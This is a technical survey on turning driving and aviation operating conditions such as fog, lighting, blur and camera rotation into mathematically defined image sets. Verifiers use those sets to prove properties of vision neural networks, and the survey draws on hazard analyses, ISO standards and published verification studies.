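# From Operating Conditions to Verifiable Perturbation Sets for Neural Network Vision

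## How an operating condition becomes a set of images that can be checked

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves on every input in a stated set, including inputs it has never been run on. This is attractive for systems that steer or land by camera because fog density varies continuously, while a test drive samples only one density on one road. Even a thousand drives would leave other densities untested.

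Safety engineers define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, light, speed and so on in which they designed the system to work. They also carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the system or its surroundings could lead to harm. This analysis identifies triggering conditions, which are circumstances such as glare that make a fault-free system behave dangerously. Engineers describe all of these conditions in words, such as "low sun", "light fog" or "camera knocked out of alignment". A verifier, the program that does the proving, needs a mathematically defined set of images, so somebody has to translate the words into such a set. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, a study of steering networks in simulated bad weather, argue that modelling the disturbance limits formal methods in automated driving more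 than solving the resulting mathematics does. Albarghouthi (2021), in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, takes the same view of the whole field, that specification is harder than verification.

### What a vision network computes

A vision network is a function from one list of numbers to another. The input list holds one number for each pixel in each colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A classifier computes a probability for each label in a fixed set, such as "car" or "airplane", and returns the most probable label. Other networks output a control command. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at the chip maker NVIDIA that turns the picture from a single front camera directly into a steering command. The network has about 250,000 learned parameters in nine layers.

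Most layers form weighted sums of their inputs and then apply an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Anyone who has the weights can follow this arithmetic exactly, but nobody has a definition of the right answer. As Albarghouthi points out, people use networks to recognise cats because they cannot write down mathematically what recognising a cat involves. They can write down narrower properties that a good network should have, and a verifier checks those.

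### What a verifier takes in and what it returns

A query to a verifier consists of a network f, a precondition P that picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition Q that states a property of the output. The problem is to decide whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). The verifier may return a proof that the property holds throughout the set, a counterexample, or nothing conclusive, often because time ran out. A counterexample is an input in the set whose output breaks the property, which anyone can check by running the network on it. In the main track of this year's competition between verifiers, the winning tool produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP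 2026)*).

Most verifiers prove a property by computing bounds layer by layer. Suppose one input lies between 0 and 1, another between 2 and 3, and a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂. Its value must lie between 2 and 5, and a ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. Repeating this for each layer gives an interval for the network's output. This bound is sound, meaning that it contains every output the network can give on the set, though it may be wider than the true range. If the interval lies within the safe limits, the property holds for the whole set. Plain intervals are often much too wide because they don't track how quantities depend on one another. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that adds x to −x. The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval bounds range from −1 to 1. Better methods carry upper and lower bounds for each neuron as linear functions of the input, and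 enclose a ReLU between straight lines when its input could have either sign. If the final interval is still too wide, the verifier can split such a ReLU into a case where it is on and a case where it is off, and bound each case separately. This is branch and bound, which *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes as turning one large problem into two more manageable ones. The leading tools in this year's competition combine it with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

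The meaning of a failed proof depends on the verification method. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) distinguish complete methods, which fail only when a counterexample exists, from incomplete ones, which solve an easier, relaxed version of the problem. When an incomplete method fails, either the network misbehaves somewhere in the set or the bound was too loose. Complete methods, however, solve an NP-complete problem, and the computation they need grows steeply with network size.

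Computing requirements also explain why two kinds of guarantee are in use. A deterministic certificate guarantees that the set contains no failing input. A statistical certificate relies on random sampling and holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. The statistical guarantee is weaker, but in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), the statistical method finished on large networks that label every pixel of an image, while the deterministic tools ran out of memory on the same hardware. Solvers therefore still limit what can be verified, however well the operating condition is modelled.

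Even a deterministic certificate depends on the software that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, including the winner, which had one. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real-number arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its calculations, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

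### From a condition to a set in five steps

Most published verification work does not derive its input set from an operating condition. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the images a network will receive in use, so researchers take images from a dataset, called anchor images, and draw a small region around each. The region is usually a norm ball, in which every pixel may change independently by up to some limit ε. Albarghouthi's textbook example starts from the phrase "slightly brighter or darker" and formalises it as every pixel lying within 0.1 of its original value. This norm ball contains far more than brighter and darker versions of the image, because some pixels can brighten while others darken.

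Building a set for a named condition takes five steps, illustrated here with a traffic-sign camera that has turned slightly on its mounting.

1. Name the condition, from the ODD or the hazard analysis: the camera has turned on its mount.
2. Choose a physical parameter that measures it. Here that is yaw, the angle of rotation about the vertical axis. For haze it could be the density, for lighting the height of the sun.
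3. Choose an image model, meaning a formula, a learned network or a renderer that maps a value of the parameter to pixel values. For yaw, geometry supplies one: for each pixel in the turned view, an equation gives the point in the original image from which its value comes.
4. Choose a parameter range, the interval of strengths over which the property must hold, such as yaw from 0 to 5 degrees.
5. Attach the set to an anchor image, say a photograph of a stop sign, and state an output property, say that the label remains "stop".

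The result is a perturbation set, which contains all the images that the stated change can make from the anchor over the stated range. If x₀ is the anchor, g the image model, κ the parameter and B its range, the set is {g(x₀, κ) : κ in B}. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues define sets in this general way in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019), and note that the ordinary norm ball is the special case with one parameter for every pixel value. Their method builds the image model out of network layers and places it in front of the network under test. The combined network takes an angle or a brightness shift as input instead of pixels, and a standard verifier can bound its output over the range.

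Testing many values of a parameter does not prove that the network is correct at the values between them. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of an attacker who rotates an image from 0 to 90 degrees in a million steps. The network may pass at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees but fail at an angle between them. When a parameter takes only whole values, such as the number of pixels an image shifts, a computer can check every one because their number is limited.

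The fifth step matters more than it seems to, because a result for one anchor image holds only for that image. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods for networks, gives the example of a photograph of a car. A proof that any rotation within 5 degrees leaves the label unchanged does not extend to another photograph. Ghalan and colleagues therefore repeated their calculation at 133 camera positions along a single road.

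The output property also needs a source. For classifiers, the common choice is "the label does not change", which depends on the anchor's label being correct. For a driving network, *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states a property in ordinary language, that the network always predicts a right turn when the image indicates one. Ghalan and colleagues derived theirs from the widths of the car and lane. A car 2.164 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.668 m to spare on each side, and they calculated how large a sustained steering error would use up that margin.

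### Why the shape of the set matters

A two-pixel example shows what the image model contributes. The anchor image has pixels x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and the network outputs x₁ − x₂, which is roughly what an edge detector computes. The output on the anchor is 0.2, and it must stay above 0.1.

Suppose a change in lighting shifts both pixels by the same amount b, anywhere from −0.1 to +0.1. The output is (0.6 + b) − (0.4 + b) = 0.2 for every b, so the requirement holds. A norm ball of the same size lets x₁ range from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5 independently. The difference can then be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the requirement fails. The verifier will return a counterexample such as x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, which is correct because the network does output 0 there. But a change in overall brightness can't produce that image, because it can't darken one pixel while lightening its neighbour. Plotted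 with x₁ and x₂ as axes, the ball is a square and the brightness changes form its diagonal.

The verifier also has to preserve the diagonal. If it first converts the brightness family into separate intervals for x₁ and x₂, it is analyzing the square again, and the bound returns to 0 to 0.4. It has to represent both pixels as expressions in the shared variable b, so that b cancels in the subtraction. Albarghouthi shows the same thing in the notation of zonotopes, which are shapes built from shared variables. Two coordinates with separate variables make a box, while two that share one variable make a line.

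If the requirement had held over the whole square, it would also have held on the diagonal, which lies inside it. In the same way, a proof over a ball wide enough to include a picture of the road at night would cover that picture. Ghalan and colleagues object that any such ball must also include pictures that no camera could produce. They go a little too far in concluding that a bound over it is therefore uninformative about the disturbances vehicles meet, but proofs over balls this large rarely succeed. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) make the objection more carefully in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, a study of camera movement in front of flat surfaces such as signs. They argue that a big enough ball might contain the transformed images, but that the bounds over it are too loose to prove anything.

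The gap is much larger for real images. A colour image of 200 × 66 pixels, a format that Ghalan and colleagues used for one of their steering networks, holds 200 × 66 × 3 = 39,600 values. All of these vary independently in a norm ball, whereas only one number varies in a brightness family. The verifier can cut that number's range into pieces and bound each piece separately, which tightens the result with little extra computation. Ghalan and colleagues used 16 pieces per camera position. Cutting each of the 39,600 ranges in the norm ball just once would produce 2 to the power 39,600 pieces, a number with almost 12,000 digits.

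### Three ways the chain can fail

A thin set makes a proof possible but also makes it easy to prove something about the wrong images. The chain from operating condition to image set can fail in three ways.

A condition may be left out because nobody listed it, or because it was listed but then dropped for lack of a usable image model. Ghalan and colleagues, for example, dropped rain because its random element in their simulator did not fit a set built from two fixed frames.

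The image model may be wrong, in which case the set contains images that resemble the condition but misses the ones it actually produces. Looking similar is not enough to rule this out. The same researchers abandoned a standard fog formula that matched their simulator's fog reasonably well, because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

The range may also be wrong. If it is too narrow, the real camera will turn further than the proof covers, and if it is too wide, engineers will reject a network for failing at perturbation strengths that never occur in use. Narrow ranges are tempting because they are easier to pass. In Durand and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the share of images they could verify was 76% for yaw up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10 degrees.

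None of these faults leaves a trace in the verifier's output. The proof is still a correct proof about the set in the query.

Four approaches to building the set are in use. The first writes the image model as a formula, the second learns it from images of the condition, and the third computes it with a renderer. The fourth starts from the safety requirement and works back to the images for which it must hold. The approaches differ in fidelity and coverage. Fidelity is whether a set contains the images the condition really produces, judged also by how those images affect the network. Coverage is whether the verified sets together include everything the hazard analysis identified or only the tractable part.

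## What hazard analyses and operating-domain standards provide

Safety engineers already have methods for naming the condition, which is the first step of the chain. They usually write the hazard analysis and the ODD before anyone considers a verifier, so all four approaches to building a set start from these documents.

### A checklist of visual hazards

A hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) is a systematic search that began in the chemical industry. Analysts divide a system into parts, list the parameters that describe each part, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "more", "less" and "no". For a pipe, combining "flow" with "no" might suggest a stuck valve. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision in general.

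They worked with words because they saw no workable mathematical alternative. A small greyscale image of 640 × 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 different forms. Testers normally handle such numbers by grouping inputs that should produce the same behaviour and testing one from each group, but groups such as all images that show a tree cannot be defined mathematically.

Their model describes how information flows from the scene to the algorithm. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, strikes objects, and reaches the camera, whose data the algorithm processes. A hazard is anything that causes a loss of information along this route. The researchers divided the route into seven parts, counting single objects and groups of objects separately, and the camera's optics and electronics separately. They described these parts with 52 parameters. The medium, for example, has transparency,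 spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. They also added guide words for space and time, such as "close" and "faster", to the seven that every HAZOP uses, for a total of 17.

That gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked through each part, and the group then compared and discussed the results, which took a year. Some combinations had several meanings and others had none. For example, "close" means nothing for a camera's electronics. The final list has 947 entries, and the table shows simplified versions of four. The entry about particles comes from Zendel's (2023) dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, which collects the later work on the checklist.

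| Part and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Medium, particles | Faster | Particles move faster than expected | Blurred particles hide the scene |
| Object, texture | No | The surface is uniform | Matching two camera views becomes unreliable |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Detail disappears in the dark |

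The weakness of such entries for verification is that they give the direction of a change but not its size. "More light than expected" names a condition and suggests a parameter, but does not specify how much more light.

Zendel and colleagues checked that the listed hazards make a difference for stereo vision, which estimates depth by matching images from two cameras. Six experts went through the list and set aside 552 entries as inapplicable and 106 as impossible to judge from the images alone, which left 289. They then searched three standard datasets for these. KITTI, a collection of outdoor street scenes, contained 76, and two sets of indoor scenes contained 34 and 57. Many effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources were missing from all three, so a good score on these datasets is little evidence of how a system performs in fog.

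The researchers ran six stereo algorithms on images in which the experts had outlined the hazardous areas. Error rates in the outlined areas were between 1.05 and 2.23 times those for whole images. Boxes of the same size at random positions gave about the same error rates as whole images, so the small size of the areas does not explain the difference. A later analysis, which Zendel reprints, found the difference statistically significant for five of the six algorithms. This is decent evidence that experts with a checklist can identify the difficult parts of an image, but not that the checklist is complete, and none of the six algorithms was a neural network.

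The team then built WildDash, a dataset of road scenes based on the checklist, so that developers can see how much each hazard lowers a system's performance. The full online list has 1,470 entries, and other researchers have drawn eight image transformations from it for use in requirements. The same later analysis describes ideal test data that would come close to a perturbation set, with each hazard present at steadily increasing strength so that testers could find the point at which an algorithm fails.

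### Triggering conditions in road vehicles

Most of the hazards in the checklist are losses of image quality, while a traditional hazard analysis deals with injuries and deaths. Zendel connects the two through the car industry's concept of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, was published in 2022 and covers vehicles that behave dangerously because their design cannot cope with the circumstances, even though nothing has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electronics that break down.

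In ISO 21448, a triggering condition causes harm only in combination with a weakness in the design, called a functional insufficiency. For example, if a lane-keeping network loses the lane markings in low sun, the car may drift out of its lane, but the same sun may be harmless to a car with a different network or a second sensor. Studying glare alone therefore cannot settle whether it is a triggering condition. A proof that a network gives no wrong output on any image in a set of glare images answers part of the question for that network.

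ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. It aims to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Verification can help only with known hazardous scenarios, since an engineer has to name a condition before building a perturbation set for it. Manufacturers depend on driving many kilometres, randomised simulation and field reports to find unknown hazards.

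ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to components that use AI. It covers programming errors, hardware faults, and wrong outputs from correctly built networks. Developers are to derive the AI component's safety requirements from those for the whole vehicle, choose data that fit the component's requirements, and argue from evidence that the remaining errors are tolerable. For verification, a safety requirement written for the network is a better source of output properties than the usual requirement that the label stay unchanged.

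### How ISO 34503 describes an operating domain

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) gives manufacturers a common scheme for writing down an ODD. It applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions (levels 3 and 4 of the industry's automation scale).

The scheme sorts conditions into scenery, such as road types, junctions and lane markings; environmental conditions; and moving things, including the vehicle itself. The environmental branch matters most for images. It covers weather, particulates, illumination and connectivity, though connectivity is less relevant here. Weather divides into air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall. Particulates are matter suspended in the air, such as dust or fog droplets.

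Engineers normally measure rainfall in millimetres per hour, illumination (the light falling on a surface) in lux, and fog by visibility, the distance in metres at which an observer can still make out an object. ISO means measurements like these when it calls for objective boundaries. "Light rain" may mean different things to a city council buying a shuttle service and to the company building it, and ISO expects both to write ODDs, at whatever level of detail suits them. The standard does not cover procedures for testing the individual conditions or monitoring them on the road.

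ISO distinguishes the ODD, which is a specification of the vehicle, from the target operational domain, the real conditions where it will be used. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence of the real place, so the vehicle must be able to recognise that it has left its ODD and carry out a fallback manoeuvre. For a verifier, the ODD limit is the natural candidate for the end of a parameter range. If the ODD permits fog down to a visibility of 200 metres, a proof that covers visibility only down to 400 metres omits the thickest fog the vehicle is supposed to handle.

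Developers have to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it the scenarios cover, but demonstrating complete coverage is much harder. ISO also calls for scenarios outside the ODD, to check that nobody can use the system where it was not designed to work.

### The aviation counterpart

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole AI-based system must function, and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the machine-learning component inside it. A car engineer's ODD is thus closer to EASA's operational domain than to its ODD. EASA makes this distinction in a concept paper on machine learning that assists or works alongside humans. It describes the paper as a first set of objectives to prepare for later rules, and applies them to cases that include a visual landing guidance system and a taxiing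 system.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) shows why there are two levels. Aircraft engineers write requirements for the whole aircraft and then allocate them to systems, subsystems and individual items. The paper treats the operating domain the same way, passing it down from the aircraft to the machine-learning constituent and then to each model. A constituent is one or more trained models together with the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. At every level, engineers list parameters and their permitted values. Some parameters describe the environment, and for optical sensors these include brightness, contrast and blur. Others describe the aircraft's operation, such as pitch and yaw, or the health of its equipment.

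Their example is a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. A constituent used during take-off must cover speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet (some airports lie below sea level). The developers lack enough data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so they limit the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The constituent must still handle altitudes between −1,300 and 0 feet, perhaps by detecting that the model does not apply. A proof covering every input in the model's domain would not cover those altitudes, and anyone who mistook the model's ODD for the aircraft's would miss the gap.

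The example also shows how a specified limit can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the requirements do not exclude them, the limit observed in operation may be nearer Mach 0.5, and the engineers will have specified the domain too narrowly.

Kaakai and colleagues sort data by their position relative to the domain. Nominal points lie in the interior, edge cases on a boundary and outliers outside. Two other categories arise from mistakes. An "inlier" looks normal only because of a data-handling error, such as mixing up units. A "novelty" lies inside the domain according to the listed parameters, but would lie outside it if the engineers had listed one more. Suppose an ODD limits fog density but doesn't mention the sun. A foggy image with the sun low behind the fog may be within every stated limit and look nothing like the images used in development. A verified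 set is most misleading in this situation, because checking the parameters reveals no problem.

The categories are meant to feed into an industry standard that EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, is writing with the engineering society SAE (ED-324 at EUROCAE, ARP6983 at SAE). EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026, with reports on supporting information and use cases to follow in mid-2027. Until the standard is published, aviation has only research papers and regulators' concept papers on machine learning.

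### A hazard traced down to a network

A study by the engine maker GE Aerospace and its partners for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how far an engineer can get with the existing methods. The study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), analyses a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. "DAL A" is the most demanding assurance level in aviation, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three neural networks. Each network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line, and a flight management system turns the estimates into steering commands.

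The team started from the failure "incorrect lateral steering", which it rated catastrophic. Misleading estimates from the camera subsystems can cause this failure, and what the team calls a robustness failure can cause those misleading estimates. In a robustness failure, a network gives wrong estimates because its training data lacked common disturbances, such as noise, tilt and stretching. To prevent this, the team required the training data to include all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output under the foreseeable operating conditions.

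The trace is good, but it doesn't provide everything a verifier needs. The requirement governs the training data, while a proof needs a statement about the network's output. It also specifies no noise level or tilt angle. Paul and colleagues describe the requirement as notional and treat its quality as out of scope. They expect a hierarchy of customers, engineers and regulators to agree on the detailed operating conditions.

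The images came from a flight simulator under four conditions: morning, afternoon, overcast and night. A network trained only on morning images had an average error of 2.3 in the morning and 103.4 at night, measured as the summed squared error of its two estimates. Training on all four conditions reduced the night-time error to 15.7, which was still at least four times the error in any other condition. The dataset's "night" label does not include a measurement of how dark the runway was, so nobody could use it to set the limits of a parameter range.

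Before an image reaches the network, the software shrinks it to 8 × 16 pixels and shifts all the values so that their average is 0.5. If a change in lighting adds the same amount to every pixel of the camera image, the shift subtracts it again, and the network's input does not change as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. A set built from uniform brightness changes would therefore contain only a single network input, and a proof over it would be worthless as evidence about lighting. Multiplying every pixel by a constant changes the contrast, and the shift does not undo that. An engineer therefore has to know where in the processing a condition acts. Paul and colleagues leave this processing out of their safety argument, assuming that somebody verifies it separately.

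The second detail is that the flight management system guards against wrong estimates by announcing a failure when the inputs from all three subsystems disagree for ten cycles in a row. That works for an error in one camera or an odd response by one network. But fog or low sun affects all three cameras at once, and if the networks all err in the same direction, their estimates may not disagree. The design also filters out unusual images, but this replaces a wrong estimate with a missing one, and the team rates the loss of all three estimates as catastrophic too. The networks themselves therefore have to handle conditions within the ODD, and a proof would be most valuable for these conditions.

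### From millimetres per hour to pixel values

Of the standards discussed here, the one on formal methods for neural networks comes closest to meeting a verifier's needs. The draft that ISO/IEC circulated in 2022 defines a network's domain as its set of possible inputs, "characterized by attributes of the environment". The user should define these attributes clearly and bound them in the specification, and the attributes should allow the user to "morph" one input into another. This provides most of what a perturbation set requires, since the attributes are physical parameters, their bounds are the parameter ranges, and the image model does the morphing. But the user must still decide which attributes to include, where to set the bounds and what function to use for the morphing. For changes in weather or lighting, the draft refers to verification against relevant "proxy specifications", so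 the engineer must also judge whether a proxy is relevant.

ISO/IEC also explains why cameras are difficult. When each input to a network has its own meaning, as in systems that prevent collisions between aircraft, an engineer can state the valid values directly. In the take-off example above, if a network takes speed and altitude as inputs, "Mach 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 15,000 feet" is already a set that a verifier can use, without any image model. A camera network has no input for fog density. Its inputs are thousands of pixel values that mean nothing individually, and the ODD contains no limits for them.

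Converting an ODD limit into a set of image perturbations takes information that the ODD does not contain. For example, a pixel's brightness depends on the light falling on the scene, how much of it the surface reflects, the lens aperture, the exposure time and the camera's processing. A camera that doubles its exposure time when the light halves will produce an image of about the same brightness, with more motion blur. Two cars on the same road at 500 lux can therefore record quite different images, even though both meet a limit of "at least 500 lux".

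Rain is harder to convert into changes in an image. A rate in millimetres per hour measures the depth of water that reaches the ground, and a few large drops or many small ones can produce the same rate. A drop 2 mm across falls at roughly 6.5 metres per second, so it travels 6.5 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure and leaves a streak, but only 6.5 mm during a 1-millisecond exposure, when it looks more like a dot. Drops on the lens or windscreen change the image differently, and the rainfall rate alone does not determine how many there are. Visibility is the most convenient of the three measures because it describes an optical effect directly, but calculating how fog changes a pixel still requires the distance to whatever that pixel shows. Neither the hazard checklist nor any of these standards explains how to convert the measures into changes in pixel values.

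## Writing lighting, haze, blur and sensor noise as formulas

The most direct way to calculate pixel values from a physical measure is with an equation that relates them. Optics and meteorology had many such equations long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. An engineer can use one without training images or a simulator, and a regulator can check it on paper.

Formulas also suit verifiers because most have only one or two parameters, so splitting the parameter ranges takes little compute. Engineers can take the limits of a physical parameter from the ODD. Many formulas are also linear once an engineer has chosen the anchor image, because the pixel values are then constants and only the strength of the condition varies. A verifier can represent a linear set exactly, so if it fails to prove a property that holds, the looseness comes from how it approximates the network.

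### Brightness and contrast

A change in brightness adds b to every pixel, and a change in contrast multiplies every pixel by 1 + c, so a pixel with value x becomes (1 + c)x + b. Since the anchor image fixes x, this expression is linear in c and b. A single layer in front of the network can therefore compute the whole perturbed image, with c and b as its inputs and the anchor's pixel values among its weights.

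In the earlier two-pixel example, the new layer computes 0.6(1 + c) + b and 0.4(1 + c) + b. The network subtracts the second from the first, so b cancels as before and the output is 0.2(1 + c). As long as neither pixel reaches black or white, the output stays above the required 0.1 for any loss of contrast smaller than a half.

Real pixels can reach black (0) or white (1), and a camera cannot record values outside that range. Mohapatra and colleagues built this limit into the layer with two ReLUs per pixel. If y is the value before clipping, the clipped value is ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1). For y = 1.1 this gives 1.1 − 0.1 = 1, for y = 0.7 it gives 0.7, and for any negative y it gives 0. They wrote hue, saturation and lightness with ReLUs too, because the functions involved are piecewise linear.

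Their 2019 results are old, but they isolate what the added layer contributes. For a traffic-sign network with four layers of 256 neurons, the researchers could certify an average lightness change of only 0.0025 when they converted the change into a norm ball. With the added layer they certified 0.134, and after splitting the range into pieces, 0.332. A search for failures succeeded at 0.365 on average, so little room for improvement remained. Each certificate ruled out only one wrong label, picked at random for each image, so certificates against all wrong labels would be no larger and probably smaller.

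### Haze and fog

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) wrote formulas for haze, contrast and blur. Their haze formula blends the image with a single haze colour C, so a pixel x becomes (1 − h)x + hC, where the strength h runs from 0 (no haze) to 1 (a blank image of colour C). They gave this formula, which is linear in h, to the complete verifier Marabou as a list of constraints, together with the condition that some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If no values satisfy all the constraints, the network classifies the image correctly at every haze strength in the range.

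The formal part of the study was small and is now dated. It covered 30 images of one speed sign, each 32 × 32 pixels, and two small networks with accuracies of 82% and 85%. For each image, the researchers searched for the lowest haze strength that caused an error. The thresholds from the proofs matched those from ordinary testing in all 30 cases. With a single parameter, closely spaced tests are strong evidence, so a proof adds less than it would for a set with many dimensions.

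On one image, the two networks tolerated the same norm ball, with a limit of 0.002 per pixel, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. On another image, the network that tolerated the smaller norm ball withstood more haze. An engineer who ranked the networks by norm ball would therefore sometimes choose the one that withstands less haze.

In tests, two of the larger networks appeared almost immune to haze on one of the seven speed signs because both assigned that sign's label to a completely blank image. A proof of the usual output property, that the label stays the same, up to h = 1 would have been correct but useless, so the haze range has to stop while the sign is still legible.

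Paterson and colleagues only tested contrast and blur. Their contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) followed by clipping, is not linear in ε because ε appears in the denominator. Substituting s = 1/(1 − ε) gives 0.5 + s(x − 0.5), which is linear in s before clipping. The choice of parameter alone may therefore determine whether a verifier can represent a condition exactly.

The haze formula has a more serious problem, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Harald Koschmieder, a German meteorologist, described this in 1924. In Koschmieder's law a surface appears with the intensity

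I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd).

J is the intensity of the surface in clear air, A is the intensity of the fog, d is the distance, and t is the share of light that gets through. The density β is roughly 3/V for a visibility of V metres, because exp(−3) is about 0.05 and people can no longer make out an object when its contrast falls to around 5%.

With a visibility of 50 metres, β = 0.06. In fog with A = 0.8, a dark surface with J = 0.2 appears at about 0.47 from 10 metres away, where t is 0.55, and at about 0.67 from 25 metres away, where t is 0.22. The uniform formula can match the first value with h = 0.45 or the second with h = 0.78, but it cannot produce both in one image because it always maps equal pixels to equal pixels. Widening the range of h therefore cannot make the set contain a scene that shows the surface at both distances.

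Koschmieder's law requires a depth for each pixel. A laser scanner or a simulator can supply it, and on a flat road it can be calculated from the camera's height and focal length. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, road that appears 150 rows below the horizon is 10 metres away, and road 60 rows below it is 25 metres away. The depths of cars and signs standing on the road must be measured separately. Errors in depth widen the perturbation set. If the 25-metre distance is uncertain by 10%, the pixel's value can lie anywhere from 0.64 to 0.68.

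Once the depths are known, fog still has only one parameter, β, and an engineer can get its range from the ODD. A minimum visibility of 200 metres gives β a range of 0 to 0.015. DeepCert's h has no such link to visibility, and Paterson and colleagues call it a proxy for density. The formula is no longer linear, because β is inside an exponential. The average of a picture in thin fog and one in thick fog is therefore not a picture in medium fog, but Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a single pass of a linear-bound verifier always covers such averages too. Splitting the range of β into pieces removes most of these extra images. For the surface at 25 metres, with β from 0 to 0.06, a straight line between the two ends misses the true curve by up to 0.08, and using 16 pieces reduces the error to below 0.001.

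The law describes light, but most cameras store pixel values on a curve that gives dark tones more of the scale, so the formula has to be applied before the curve. If 0.2 and 0.8 are stored values on a typical curve with an exponent of 2.2, the surface appears at 0.57 and 0.72 instead of 0.47 and 0.67. The law also assumes evenly lit fog, which is reasonable by day but wrong at night, when a car's own headlights light up the fog just in front of it. A good visual match is not enough to validate a fog formula, as Ghalan and colleagues found with the one they abandoned.

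### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights form a grid called the kernel and add up to 1 so that the overall brightness stays the same. DeepCert took the weights from a bell curve, and these weights are not linear in the curve's width.

*Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) avoids this by interpolating linearly between the identity kernel, which has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere and leaves the image unchanged, and the kernel of the full blur. For a camera shaking at 45 degrees, the full 3 × 3 kernel has ⅓ in each of the three entries on one diagonal. At strength z, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3 and the other two are z/3 each, so the weights sum to 1 for every z. Because the kernel is linear in z and the anchor is constant, the blurred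 image is also linear in z. A single added layer is again enough, and any machine-learning library can calculate its weights.

The method works on networks far larger than those in the older studies. The researchers trained a ResNet18 network with 11.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. The table shows how many of 50 correctly classified images they could verify against box blur, which averages all pixels in a square.

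| Width of the square | Strength up to 0.2 | Strength up to 0.6 | Strength up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 46 | 43 | 32 |
| 5 pixels | 46 | 35 | 22 |
| 7 pixels | 46 | 38 | 14 |
| 9 pixels | 46 | 37 | 10 |

The verifier found a counterexample for every image it could not verify, and no query ran out of time, so the falling numbers reflect the network's weaknesses and not the solver's. A 9-pixel blur covers more than a quarter of the width of these small images, so failures there are not surprising. An older method, which allowed every kernel with entries between 0 and 1, verified none of the 50 images at any blur width. It let each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values nearby, which brings back the problems of the norm ball.

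The results also depended on the direction of the shake, which a test in one direction would have missed. On small networks that read handwritten digits, 36 of 45 images withstood the strongest 9-pixel shake at 90 degrees, but only 13 did at 135 degrees.

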